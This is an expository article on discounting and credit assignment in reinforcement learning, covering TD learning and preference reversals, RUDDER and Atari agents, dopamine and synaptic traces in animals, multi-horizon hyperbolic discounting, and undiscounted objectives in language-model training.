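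Let an agent pass repeatedly through a chain of situations that ends in a reward of 1 unit. Set γ = 1, so that the agent has no reason to discount. All estimates start at zero, and the agent updates each one in order as it moves along the chain. Write w(k, n) for the estimate k updates back from the reward after n episodes. The update at k = 1 uses the reward itself. Every other update uses the next estimate along the chain, which the agent hasn't yet changed in this episode. So

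w(k, n) = (1 − η) × w(k, n − 1) + η × w(k − 1, n − 1), with w(0, n) = 1.

The same equation gives the probability of getting at least k heads in n tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability η. This happens if the first n − 1 tosses give at least k heads and the last is tails, or if the first n − 1 give at least k − 1 heads and the last is heads. The fraction of the reward that the agent has learned therefore equals this probability.

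With η = 0.1 and n = 20, the fractions for k = 1 to 5 are 0.878, 0.608, 0.323, 0.133 and 0.043. Suppose the agent has been through two such chains 20 times each. One gives 1 unit of reward after k steps, and the other gives 3 units after k + 2 steps.

| k | Estimate for 1 unit | Estimate for 3 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.878 | 0.969 | larger |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.399 | smaller |
| 3 | 0.323 | 0.130 | smaller |

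A fully trained agent would take the 3 units every time. After 20 episodes, the agent waits for the 3 units when both rewards are close, but takes the single unit when both are one step further away. Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons showed the opposite reversal, choosing the smaller, sooner reward when both were close and the larger, later one when both were further away.

The direction of this reversal is the same for every learning rate and number of episodes. One further step of delay leaves 69 per cent of the learned value at k = 1, 53 per cent at k = 2 and 41 per cent at k = 3. This percentage rises with delay for a hyperbolic discounter and stays the same for an exponential one. Here it always falls, because each further step into the tail of a binomial distribution removes a larger proportion of what remains. A γ below 1 would multiply all the percentages by γ, and they would still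 fall.

More training moves the switch to longer delays. After 100 episodes of each chain, the agent waits for the 3 units up to k = 13 and takes the single unit from k = 14 onward. Experimenters can use this to identify the cause of a reversal. As training continues, a reversal caused by incomplete learning should move to longer delays, while one caused by the discount function should stay where it is.

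Learning from full returns removes the effect. If the agent updates at the end of each episode, moving every estimate towards the total reward it received, the fraction learned after n episodes is 1 − (1 − η)^n at every distance. After 20 episodes, the two options are worth 0.878 and 2.635 whatever the value of k, so the agent always waits for the larger reward. Updating the situations in reverse order helps less, because although some of the reward reaches the start of the chain in the first episode, it is only η^k of the total.

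Policy training can produce the same backward reversal. Suppose the value function is accurate for the last nine steps before a reward and zero before that, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. Each of the last ten steps of a delay then reduces the reward's weight by 1 per cent, and each earlier step reduces it by about 6 per cent. If the agent can have 1 unit now or 1.5 units in ten steps, the later reward has a weight of 1.36, so training favours waiting. If both delays are ten steps longer, the smaller reward has a weight of 0.90 and the larger 0.73, so training favours the smaller reward.

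Uneven experience could still lead to a reversal like the pigeons'. An agent might have practised waiting for 3 units 100 times from the distant position (k = 2) but only 10 times from the near one (k = 1), learning the two positions separately. It would then value the 3 units at 2.98 from far away and 0.21 from close up, so it would plan to wait but take the single unit once it was close. This requires an odd training history, so incomplete learning is an unlikely explanation if many agents with different histories show the animal pattern.

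### An agent that stops waiting stops learning

In the k = 2 row of the table, the smaller reward has the higher estimate after 20 episodes of each option. If the agent then always takes the option with the higher estimate, it never goes through the other chain again. Its estimate for the 3 units stays at 0.399 while its estimate for the single unit climbs towards 1, so further training doesn't correct the mistake. An observer who saw the agent consistently choose the smaller reward might conclude that it discounts steeply, though its γ is 1.

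Occasional exploration corrects the error slowly. The agent needs ten more runs through the larger option before that estimate rises above 1. If it explores the option on one choice in 20, those ten runs take about 200 choices.

If the estimates had started well above both rewards, the agent would have overestimated the options it had learned least about and kept trying the later one. Designers sometimes use high starting values to get this effect. To measure an agent's discounting, an experimenter can instead make it try both options equally often before the choice trials, as in the rat experiments where only one lever was available on many trials.

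### Moving the reward to the action that caused it

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, tried to remove the delay altogether. Their method takes the total reward of an episode and redistributes it along the episode, ideally to the steps that caused it. They prove three results about this:

- Redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged, as long as each episode's total stays the same.
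- The best redistribution pays the agent, at each step, the change in the total reward it can expect. No expected reward then remains for later.
- Under this redistribution, the agent can compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards.

For example, suppose an episode ends with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. An action that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.3 immediately. These chances aren't known in advance, so RUDDER trains a neural network with a memory (an LSTM) to predict the episode's total reward from what has happened so far. The change in the prediction from one step to the next becomes the new reward.

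Trace-Back, one of Arjona-Medina and colleagues' test tasks, is an undiscounted choice between a smaller-sooner and a larger-later reward. An agent makes 20 moves on a small grid. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 on the second move but gains 150 at the end. If it starts any other way, it gets 50 on the second move and nothing later. Since γ is 1, the agent should accept the early loss for a total of 100. RUDDER reached 90 per cent of the best return in far fewer episodes than methods with eligibility traces at λ = 0.9, and in fewer than several methods that add artificial intermediate rewards.

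Another task shows a drawback of learning from full returns. The agent chooses between two branches of a tree and then moves at random. Each point it passes adds a little reward, but the agent receives the total only at the end. Only the first choice matters, but the random moves obscure its effect. RUDDER again learned faster at every delay tested.

They also argue that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay, because the first correction to reach an early action is so small. In the chain above, this correction is η^k of the reward, or one ten-billionth for η = 0.1 and k = 10. But larger corrections follow, and the estimate passes half its final value after about k/η episodes, or about 100 here. Learning time for a fixed chain therefore grows only in proportion to the delay. It can grow much faster when the agent also has to find the right sequence of actions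 and an early reward steers it away from the later one.

The gains were smaller across 52 Atari video games. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method. The combination learned faster than PPO alone in 32 games and slower in 20, and finished with a higher average score in 29 games and a lower one in 23. The gains were larger in four games selected for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling. They warn that the LSTM has trouble with very long episodes and can create misleading rewards.

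Researchers are still developing the idea. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) implements a small version of RUDDER for a watch-repair task, and *RREDCoT* (2026) adapts the method to reasoning by language models. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) criticises ordinary discounting for giving actions near a reward a stronger learning signal than earlier ones, regardless of which mattered, and instead redistributes reward using a model of what caused the outcome.

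Discounting after redistribution changes the objective. If the 150 units in Trace-Back arrive on the second move instead of the last, γ hardly reduces them, and the agent behaves more patiently than the original discounted objective requires. RUDDER avoids this by setting γ to 1.

### Games in which the penalty comes last

The Atari game Skiing is a well-known test of delayed reward. The player skis downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty that arrives only at the end. An agent has to connect this penalty with a turn it made hundreds of steps earlier. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report in *Agent57* that their previous agent, Never Give Up, failed to reach the human benchmark in Skiing and in Solaris, another game with long delays.

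Skiing is difficult largely because of the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away has less than 1 per cent of its full weight, so an agent that misses gates to save time may be correctly optimising its discounted objective. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) estimates that learning the game requires a γ of at least about 0.998, at which the same penalty keeps 37 per cent of its weight.

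Agent57 used discount factors (γ) from 0.99 to 0.9999. A separate program tried them and favoured those that brought the highest undiscounted scores, and in Skiing it soon settled on a high γ. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games, passing it in 51 of them within 5 billion frames but needing 78 billion for Skiing. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the slow progress in Skiing to the high γ, which makes returns noisier. An older agent, R2D2, also passed the benchmark in Skiing with γ fixed at 0.9999, but that setting made it very unstable across the full set of games.

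The agent in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* later beat Agent57 at Skiing with less than 0.1 per cent of the computation. The comparison favours the newer agent because its designers had tuned γ to suit the game. They also mention an obstacle unrelated to delay. Some agents clip every reward to a narrow range to keep learning stable, and this alone prevents them from learning Skiing.

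Results from the Atari game Solaris are better evidence that the learning process matters separately from γ. Agent57 and R2D2 have a memory, and training passes errors back through it over a fixed number of steps. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues raised that number from 80 to 160, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached higher final scores, with the largest gain in Solaris.

*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) took an approach closer to RUDDER's. Its agent learned how much each situation contributed to later rewards, and received that amount as a substitute reward on reaching it. In Skiing, this worked best when the agent ignored the game's own rewards.

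None of these experiments offered an agent the same two rewards at different distances. They show that agents can respond too weakly to late rewards, but not whether their preferences reverse.

### Traces in the brain

Synapses, the connections between neurons, also have eligibility traces. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together, the synapse enters a temporary state in which a chemical signal such as dopamine can strengthen it. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) reviews measurements of these traces. In an experiment on the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions, Yagishita and colleagues activated synapses for about a second and triggered dopamine release at various times. The synapses grew if dopamine arrived during the activation or 1 second after it, but not 4 seconds after. *Reward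 Prediction-Error Fidelity* gives the window as roughly 0.3 to 2 seconds. Some traces in the cortex last longer. Noradrenaline can strengthen a synapse there after 5 seconds, but not after 10.

Theorists had predicted traces of about this length. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who grasps a bottle on the third attempt. A trace much shorter than a second would fade before the reward arrived, while a much longer one would give the two failed attempts nearly as much credit as the successful one.

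Yet animals can learn from rewards that come much later. Psychologists call the decline in learning with delay the delay-of-reinforcement gradient. According to *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, its half-life is in the tens of seconds when no extra cues mark the wait. Cues, which can include the animal's own movements, probably make this possible. After a cue has been repeatedly paired with food, dopamine neurons respond to the cue instead of the food, so dopamine reaches the synapse while the trace is still active. When experimenters remove the cues by directly stimulating dopamine neurons as the reward, a delay of 1 second is enough to impair learning.

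This resembles generalised advantage estimation with an accurate value function, where a good prediction makes up for a short trace. If the prediction is poor, delay should matter more. The same review applies this idea to an impulsive strain of rat, originally bred for high blood pressure, and proposes that dopamine responses transfer less completely from reward to cue in these rats. As the proposal predicts, they learn less from delayed rewards than other strains do and are more likely to choose immediate ones.

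George suggests that activity in the hippocampus could also make a short trace work like a longer one. As a rat runs, this activity repeatedly sweeps through the positions just behind and ahead of the rat, far faster than the rat moves. In simulations, sweeps at 100 times the agent's speed made a 10-millisecond trace work like a one-second trace.

### Learning across a delay and choosing to wait

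In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, Cheung and Cardinal (2005) found that delay slowed learning less in rats with hippocampal damage than in normal rats, yet the damaged rats chose more impulsively. If poor learning about delayed rewards were the main cause of impulsive choice, they should have chosen more patiently. In the first experiment, rats had two levers, one of which delivered a food pellet after 0, 10 or 20 seconds. The damaged rats pressed that lever less than normal rats when food was immediate, but about as often when it came 10 seconds later.

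Cheung and Cardinal had expected this result. During a delay, a rat may connect the food with the rat's surroundings instead of with the lever, and the hippocampus helps it represent those surroundings. Damaging the hippocampus could therefore make it easier for the rat to connect the food with the lever. Part of the improvement may have a simpler cause, because the rats with hippocampal damage also waited slightly less time, on average, between their last press and the food.

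In the second experiment, other rats chose between one pellet immediately and four pellets after a delay of up to 60 seconds. Trials began every 100 seconds, so choosing the single pellet did not bring the next trial sooner. Rats with hippocampal damage chose the delayed pellets much less often than normal rats, though they still preferred four pellets to one when neither was delayed. The same type of damage made rats better at learning with delays and less willing to wait. TD(λ) similarly separates learning about delayed rewards from valuing them, since γ sets how much a fully trained agent values a delayed reward and λ mainly affects how quickly it learns about one.

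The same brain damage can impair both learning from delayed rewards and waiting for them. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* reports that damage to part of the striatum impaired rats' learning only when the reward was delayed. Damage there also makes rats choose more impulsively.

*Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* (Greville and Buehner, 2012) found no relation between how much delay weakens people's causal judgements and how steeply they discount delayed rewards. Students clicked a button and judged how strongly it caused a triangle to light up, sometimes after a delay of 2 or 5 seconds. They also chose between hypothetical sums of money now and later, with delays of up to 20 years. The students whose causal judgements suffered most from delay did not discount money more steeply (r =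 −0.11 for 89 people), and a second experiment also found no correlation. The causal measure predicted how well students did on a different causal task, so it was not just noise. But the questions about money stated every delay, so answering them required no learning.

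## How learning over several time horizons produces hyperbolic discounting

Eligibility traces can make an agent more impatient, and half-learned values can reverse its preferences in the wrong direction. An agent whose parts all discount exponentially can still show the pigeons' reversal, but it has to keep several value functions, each with its own γ, and choose its actions by the average of their values.

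Suppose an agent contains one learner for every discount factor between 0 and 1, and all of them count equally. The average weight they give to a reward t steps away is

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t).

If the learners' discount factors γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γ^t is 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbola with k = 1. At t = 1 it is the average of the numbers between 0 and 1, which is 1/2, and at t = 2 it is the average of their squares, which is 1/3. For other values of k, Fedus and colleagues give the learner with discount factor γ a weight of (1/k) × γ^(1/k − 1). With k = 0.05, about 1 per cent of the weight goes to learners with γ below 0.8.

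### Why the average changes when no learner does

In the choice between 1 unit after t steps and 2 units after t + 3 steps, a learner prefers the 2 units if its γ is above about 0.79. So 79 per cent of the learners prefer the single unit at every t, and the other 21 per cent always prefer the 2 units. The average still switches from the single unit to the 2 units at t = 2, because the values computed by learners with lower γ shrink faster as t increases. The table shows how much each group adds to the average in favour of its preferred option.

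| t | Lead of the 1 unit, from learners with γ below 0.79 | Lead of the 2 units, from learners with γ above 0.79 | Choice by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.595 | 0.095 | smaller |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 | tie |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.069 | larger |

When the single unit is immediate, the impatient learners dominate the average. Five steps earlier, a learner with γ = 0.5 values that unit at only 0.03, while a learner with γ = 0.95 still values it at 0.77, so the impatient learner's preference hardly affects the average.

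The reversal therefore depends on how the agent combines its learners. If each learner cast one vote for the option it valued more, however small the difference, the single unit would win 79 to 21 at every distance.

An agent with just two learners can reverse its preference, even though their average is not an exact hyperbola. With γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the single unit has the higher average value at t = 0 (1 against 0.98), but the 2 units have the higher average at t = 1 (0.88 against 0.73). The best model of Kane and colleagues' rats is also a weighted sum of a fast and a slow exponential. Any such average produces reversals in the same direction as the pigeons', toward the larger, later reward as both rewards become more distant, because the fraction of value that survives one more step of delay is itself an average of the learners' discount factors, and patient learners count more in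 it when the reward is more distant.

### Many learners and one action

Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish built an agent of this kind in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. It contains many small learners, each with its own table of values and a γ drawn at random between 0 and 1. All the learners learn by TD from the same actions and rewards. The agent adds up their values for each action and picks an action with probability proportional to its total.

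Kurth-Nelson and Redish measured the agent's discounting with Mazur's adjusting-delay procedure. The slope of the indifference line equalled the ratio of the two rewards, as it does for a hyperbolic discounter. With 200 learners, a hyperbola fitted the agent's discount curve almost perfectly, and the results were similar with as few as ten. When they drew more learners with a high γ, the whole agent discounted more slowly. They also note that a population of mostly very fast and very slow discounters would not produce a hyperbola.

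Kurth-Nelson and Redish show that replacing γ in the TD update with a hyperbolic discount does not produce hyperbolic discounting across several steps. Suppose a reward is ten steps away and k = 1. If the agent represents the whole wait as one situation, a single update multiplies the reward by 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.091. If it represents the wait as ten situations of one step each, every update multiplies the next value by 1/(1 + 1). After ten steps the reward has been multiplied by about 0.001, which is exponential discounting with γ = 0.5. The update uses only the value of the next situation, which does not indicate how far away the reward is, so the steep first-step discount applies at every step.

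The same thing happened when the learners had different discount factors but shared one table of values, because averaging at each step and storing the result also halves the value each time. The agent discounted hyperbolically across the chain only when it kept each learner's values separate all the way back to the choice and averaged them last.

*Don't Let Me Do That!*, a later article by the same two researchers, compares four TD models that were meant to discount hyperbolically. Only the agent with many separate learners can precommit. The other three discount hyperbolically only across a single step or where the agent has no choices to make.

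In the 1-against-2 example, suppose the agent can choose between two paths five steps before the small reward becomes available. One leads to a fork with both options, and the other leads only to the 2 units. At the fork, the average is 1 for the single unit and 0.5 for the 2 units, so suppose the agent always takes the single unit there. The path to the fork is then worth 1/6, or 0.167, and the other path is worth 2/9, or 0.222. The agent therefore takes the path without the fork, as Rachlin and Green's pigeons did when the rewards were far enough away.

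However, this works only if every learner bases its value of the fork on what the whole agent does there. If each learner instead used its own preferred choice, the patient ones would value the fork for the 2 units and the impatient ones for the single unit. The average value of the path to the fork would then be 0.236, and the agent would have no reason to avoid it. Separate Q-learners do this because the standard Q-learning update uses the best next action according to the learner's own estimates. A small choice in the training code can therefore determine whether the agent behaves like Skalse and Abate's sophisticated agent or their naive one.

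Precommitment also depends on the discount curve at long delays, which experiments often measure poorly. *Don't Let Me Do That!* gives the example of two people whose answers both fit a hyperbola with k close to 1 per day. Suppose each will choose between $100 immediately and $150 a day later, and can commit to the $150 six days before the choice. The fitted hyperbola predicts that both would commit, since six days ahead the $150 is worth $18.75 and the $100 only $14.29. But when Kurth-Nelson and Redish used each person's measured curve instead, they predicted that only one would commit. Neither person actually faced this choice, so the example shows only how sensitive the prediction is to the shape of the curve.

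### Discounting as uncertainty about risk

In 1998, the biologist Peter Sozou derived the hyperbola from a different starting point. An animal may die, or lose a promised reward, before it can collect. Fedus and colleagues set out Sozou's argument in the language of reinforcement learning. If the hazard rate is a known constant h, the chance that the reward survives for a time t is e^(−ht), which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−h). If the animal doesn't know h, it should average over the possible values:

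S(t) = ∫ p(h) e^(−ht) dh, with h running from 0 to infinity.

Here p(h) describes how likely the animal considers each hazard rate. Sozou showed that if p(h) = (1/k) × e^(−h/k), an exponential distribution with mean k, then S(t) = 1/(1 + kt). For k = 1, this belief makes all values of γ between 0 and 1 equally likely, so the integral is the same as before, but over possible hazard rates instead of learners. Other beliefs give other curves. For example, if every hazard rate between 0 and k is equally likely, S(t) = (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

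If a stranger promises you money but might break the promise, you have a sensible reason to take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but to choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. A stranger who would break the promise has probably done so long before day 365, so waiting one more day adds little risk.

Under this theory, however, the agent keeps to its plan. An agent still waiting after t steps has evidence that the hazard rate is low, since at a high rate the hazard would probably have struck by then. By Bayes' rule, its expected hazard rate falls from k to k/(1 + kt), or from 1 to 1/6 after five steps if k = 1. It therefore weights a reward at time τ by S(τ)/S(t), which is (1 + kt)/(1 + kτ), and keeps its original ranking, like the hyperbolic agent that measures time from its own first step. So an agent can discount hyperbolically at one moment without reversing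 its preferences later. In Halevy's terms, this agent's preferences are time consistent but not stationary. They would reverse only if the agent returned to its original belief about the hazard at every step.

Sozou's theory could in principle account for Ainslie and Herrnstein's results, because their birds chose only once per trial. However, birds that had collected their grain on thousands of trials had little reason to expect to lose it. The theory can't account for birds using Rachlin and Green's commitment key, because the key is useless to an agent that expects to keep to its plan.

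An agent that combines several learners can follow its original plan if it multiplies each learner's weight by its γ after every step, instead of always weighting the learners equally. The patient learners then gain influence as time passes, just as low hazard rates become more likely when the agent is uncertain about risk. Moghimi and colleagues' Atari agent adjusted its weights over time for this purpose.

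Schultheis and colleagues simulated an investor with this kind of uncertainty. At each moment, the investor could spend its income for an immediate reward or put it in a bank account that paid interest later. It spent at first and began to invest once the expected risk had fallen. In another task, an agent moving along a line went to a small nearby reward, stayed there for a while, then left for a larger one further away. With exponential discounting, neither agent's policy changed with time.

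They call these switches preference reversals, which Fedus and colleagues' fixed policy cannot reproduce. But the investor became more patient as it waited, whereas the pigeons became less patient as the food drew near. The investor's plan had also allowed for the switch from the start.

### A deep learning agent with several horizons

Fedus and colleagues applied the mixture to deep reinforcement learning. Their agent uses one neural network to interpret its situation and adds a small output layer, or head, for each discount factor. Each head learns exponentially discounted action values, and a weighted sum of the heads approximates the hyperbolic value. The extra heads add little computation because they share the rest of the network.

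A limited set of heads can't match the hyperbola at every delay. Fedus and colleagues cap the largest γ because learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1. For k = 1, a cap of 0.99 multiplies the hyperbola by 0.99^(t+1), so a reward 100 steps away gets 36 per cent of its hyperbolic weight. At long delays, the agent therefore discounts almost exponentially. Discounting at these delays can determine whether an agent precommits, as the two people with similar fitted curves illustrate.

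To test the method, Fedus and colleagues built an environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path n is n² steps long and ends in a reward of n, so path 3 takes 9 steps and gives a reward of 3. During training the agent cannot die, but it discounts rewards hyperbolically. In the test, the environment draws a hidden hazard rate for each episode, and the agent may die before it reaches the reward. If the hazard rates follow Sozou's exponential distribution with the same k, the agent's discounted values should equal the average rewards it will collect.

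They matched closely. With k = 0.05, the hyperbolic agent's mean squared error was 0.002, while agents with a single γ had errors between 0.57 and 2.8. When Fedus and colleagues gave the hyperbolic agent half the right value of k, its error rose to 0.81, and with twice the right value it rose to 0.49. The agent also lost most of its advantage when the hazard rates came from a uniform distribution, with an error of 0.24 against 0.27 for an agent with γ = 0.975.

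More accurate value estimates did not necessarily lead to better choices. With k = 0.05, paths 4 and 5 are tied for best, each worth 2.22 on average. An agent with γ = 0.975 overestimates path 4, at 2.67, but still chooses it. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that an exponential agent tuned in this way picks the right path, but argue that it would choose wrongly if the best path were unavailable or if it faced other choices between early and late rewards.

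Pathworld doesn't test for preference reversals. The agent makes one decision at the start and cannot change it later, and Fedus and colleagues did not add the same delay to every path.

Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong Atari-playing agent. The hyperbolic version beat the original in 14 of 19 randomly selected games, with three training runs per game. To find out why, they trained another version that learned all the same value functions but chose its actions with a single, fixed γ. It did about as well as the hyperbolic version, with no significant difference between them.

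So the improvement probably came from learning over several horizons, regardless of how the agent then used them. Predicting rewards over several horizons is an auxiliary task, an extra learning target that helps a network represent its situation usefully. The benefit depended on the rest of the training method. Adding the extra horizons to C51, a simpler agent than Rainbow, helped in nine of ten games. But combining them with prioritised replay, in which an agent revisits its most surprising experiences more often, hurt performance in four of the ten games.

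Atari games may be a poor test of whether choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting helps. Their main unpredictable risk is that the simulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, and this risk doesn't change from one episode to the next. An agent facing a known, constant hazard should discount exponentially.

### Discount rates in individual dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons seem to signal something like the TD error, so an animal with many discount factors might have neurons that discount at different rates. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for such neurons in mice. Each of four smells was followed by water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). The mice started licking later when the smell predicted a longer wait, so they had learned the delays.

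Masset and colleagues analysed 50 dopamine neurons. On average, the neurons responded less to smells that predicted a longer delay before a reward. Some responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest delay, while in others the response declined gradually as the delay grew. An exponential curve fitted the individual neurons slightly but consistently better than a hyperbola. In the study's preprint, the average γ is 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At the average γ, a neuron's response halves with about every 1.2 seconds of delay. It halves with about every 0.7 seconds at one standard deviation below the average, and about every 2.7 seconds at one above.

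The measured spread is somewhat narrower than an even spread of γ between 0 and 1, which would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. It would still be enough to produce a preference reversal if the brain simply averaged these neurons. The first second of delay would leave 56 per cent of a reward's value, and the next second would leave 64 per cent of what remained. The animal would take 1 unit immediately over 1.7 units a second later, but would wait for the 1.7 if both were delayed by another second. But errors in estimating each neuron's γ make the spread look wider than it is, so the true effect would be smaller.

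The differences in discount rate between neurons aren't all noise. Masset and colleagues also recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, in which mice moved along a virtual track towards a reward. Neurons that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in the other (r = 0.45 in the preprint). This suggests that the discount rate depends partly on the neuron itself, not just on the task.

Earlier work on monkeys concluded that single dopamine neurons discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues attribute that result to the use of unexpected juice to measure the response to an immediate reward. Unexpected rewards produce unusually large responses, and one high point at zero delay makes any curve look more hyperbolic. Their explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differ in species and task.

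*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (Mohebi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) measured dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum while tones predicted a possible sugar pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. Discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral part, which helps to control brief movements, and slowest in the ventral part, which helps to sustain behaviour over longer periods. Exponential and hyperbolic fits gave the same order. This order conflicts with some brain-imaging studies in which the ventral region seemed to discount especially fast.

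In a separate task with changing reward probabilities, dopamine responses in the dorsolateral striatum depended mostly on very recent rewards, while those in the ventral striatum reflected a longer history of rewards.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* suggests how a circuit could have its own discount factor. When the experimenters stimulated neurons in part of the striatum, dopamine neurons responded roughly as the temporal difference (TD) formula γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t) predicts, with a discount factor γ below 1. The balance between the positive and negative parts of the response determines γ, so circuits with different balances would discount at different rates.

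### What the neurons leave open about choice

None of the animals in the two delay experiments had to choose between an early and a late reward. The smells and tones only signaled when a reward might come. The recordings show that predictions with different horizons coexist in the brain, but a preference reversal also depends on how the brain combines them. Mohebi and colleagues say they do not address how the brain decides between these predictions, and Masset and colleagues leave open how it recruits different neurons for different tasks.

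Alternatively, the brain may use the different horizons to work out when each reward will arrive. If a reward of size R is t steps away, a learner with γ = 0.9 values it at R × 0.9^t and a learner with γ = 0.6 values it at R × 0.6^t. The ratio of the two values is 1.5^t, which depends only on t. An agent with both learners can therefore tell a small reward soon from a large reward later, even when a single learner would give them the same value.

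Masset and colleagues showed that a neural network could use three discount factors in this way to estimate a reward's timing regardless of its size. They then trained a network on the same kind of values to estimate a hyperbolically discounted value, which it did accurately. In their model, the separate values "are not used directly to produce behaviour". Instead, another network turns them into whatever the task requires. But an agent that can recover both the size and the timing of a reward can apply any discount function to them, including an exponential one, so learning over many horizons allows hyperbolic choice but doesn't require it.

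Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) extend this idea in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. Standard TD learning keeps only an average of discounted future reward. In their theory, different dopamine neurons respond to different combinations of delay and amount, and together they represent how likely each combination is. Sousa (2024) developed the theory in a doctoral thesis under the name time-magnitude reinforcement learning. The paper's supplement lists 43 identified neurons from six animals. With such a map, an animal could predict how much reward to expect and when, but it would still need a rule for choosing between 1 unit soon and 2 units later.

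Preferences could also reverse because a different system takes control. Mohebi and colleagues ask whether people and animals grow impatient near a reward because more short-sighted dopamine systems gradually take over. *Don't Let Me Do That!* describes a version in which a planning system discounts exponentially and prefers the larger reward. When the smaller reward comes within reach, an automatic urge to approach it adds to its value. The urge is absent at a distance, so the planning system can commit in advance. This resembles the economists' beta-delta model more than a hyperbola, and it requires only one discount factor plus a bonus for immediate rewards.

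These explanations make different predictions, so an experiment could compare them. For example, researchers could estimate the discount factors of an animal's dopamine neurons and then use Mazur's procedure to measure the slope of the same animal's indifference line. If the brain averages the neurons with fixed weights, the spread of the discount factors should predict the slope.

### When several horizons choose the action

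In an artificial agent, the rule for combining horizons is in the code. Many agents with several discount factors don't meet the condition for a reversal. The version of Rainbow that learned over several horizons acted on only one γ, so its objective was consistent over time. Its other value functions affected only what the network learned. Agent57 also had a range of discount factors, but it acted on one at a time.

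The hyperbolic version of Rainbow meets the condition, because it selects actions using a weighted sum of its heads, and the weights stay the same as time passes. The network model that Mohebi and colleagues used to explain their rats' dopamine is a less obvious case. It has three value functions, with time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds, and each produces its own estimate of how much better or worse an action was than expected. The training method adds the three estimates and uses the sum to adjust a single policy.

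Suppose that agent could choose between 1 unit now and 1.5 units five seconds later. If its value functions were accurate and no other rewards followed, the summed values would be 3 and 2.53, so training would favour the immediate unit. If both rewards were ten seconds further away, the sums would be 1.36 and 1.81, and training would favour the larger, later reward. Mohebi and colleagues' model was never given such a choice; it only decided whether to poke its nose into the food port. But its code contains no reference to hyperbolic discounting, and a designer could easily add up values over several horizons for other reasons.

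Some agents use different discount factors for different kinds of reward. Fedus and colleagues mention a 2018 agent by Burda and colleagues, designed for games that are hard to explore, which discounts the game's score at one rate and a bonus for novelty at another. Both count towards the same decision, so if the agent discounts novelty faster, it could prefer a nearby novelty bonus to a later gain in score but reverse that preference when both are further away. Such an agent remains consistent when choosing between two rewards of the same kind.

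An agent that averages over several horizons reverses its preference between two rewards only if its heads disagree about them. If every γ is above 0.79, all the heads prefer 2 units to 1 unit delivered three steps earlier, and so does any average of them. Designers often choose discount factors close to 1, so an experimenter may need much longer gaps or more similar amounts to find a pair on which the heads disagree. Comparing the heads' values can identify such a pair. To test whether averaging caused an observed reversal, the experimenter can let one head at a time choose the action, without any retraining. If averaging was the cause, the reversal should disappear whichever head chooses.

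## Discounting and short-horizon behaviour in the training of language models

Designers of game-playing agents often set γ close to 1, while designers of language models usually set it to exactly 1. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the usual terms of reinforcement learning: the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The reward usually comes only at the end. It might be 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, or a score from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer.

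According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1, and researchers rarely try other values. An answer always ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite without discounting. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that designers want to treat the whole answer as a single action, and γ = 1 helps the training method do that.

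### What an undiscounted objective rewards

When the discount factor γ is 1 and the only reward, R, comes at the end of the response, the return from every token is R. A correct answer of 50 tokens therefore earns the same return as a correct answer of 5,000. This objective doesn't favour earlier rewards, and nothing in it could reverse a preference.

Models trained this way can produce very long reasoning. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) rewarded two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, only for correct answers. The models' reasoning grew during training until much of it no longer fitted within the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell.

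Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the most popular training methods, treats all tokens in an answer alike, so it does not introduce a preference for early reward when the objective has none. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the other three has −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the first token gets as much credit as the last, as it would with an eligibility trace that does not decay.

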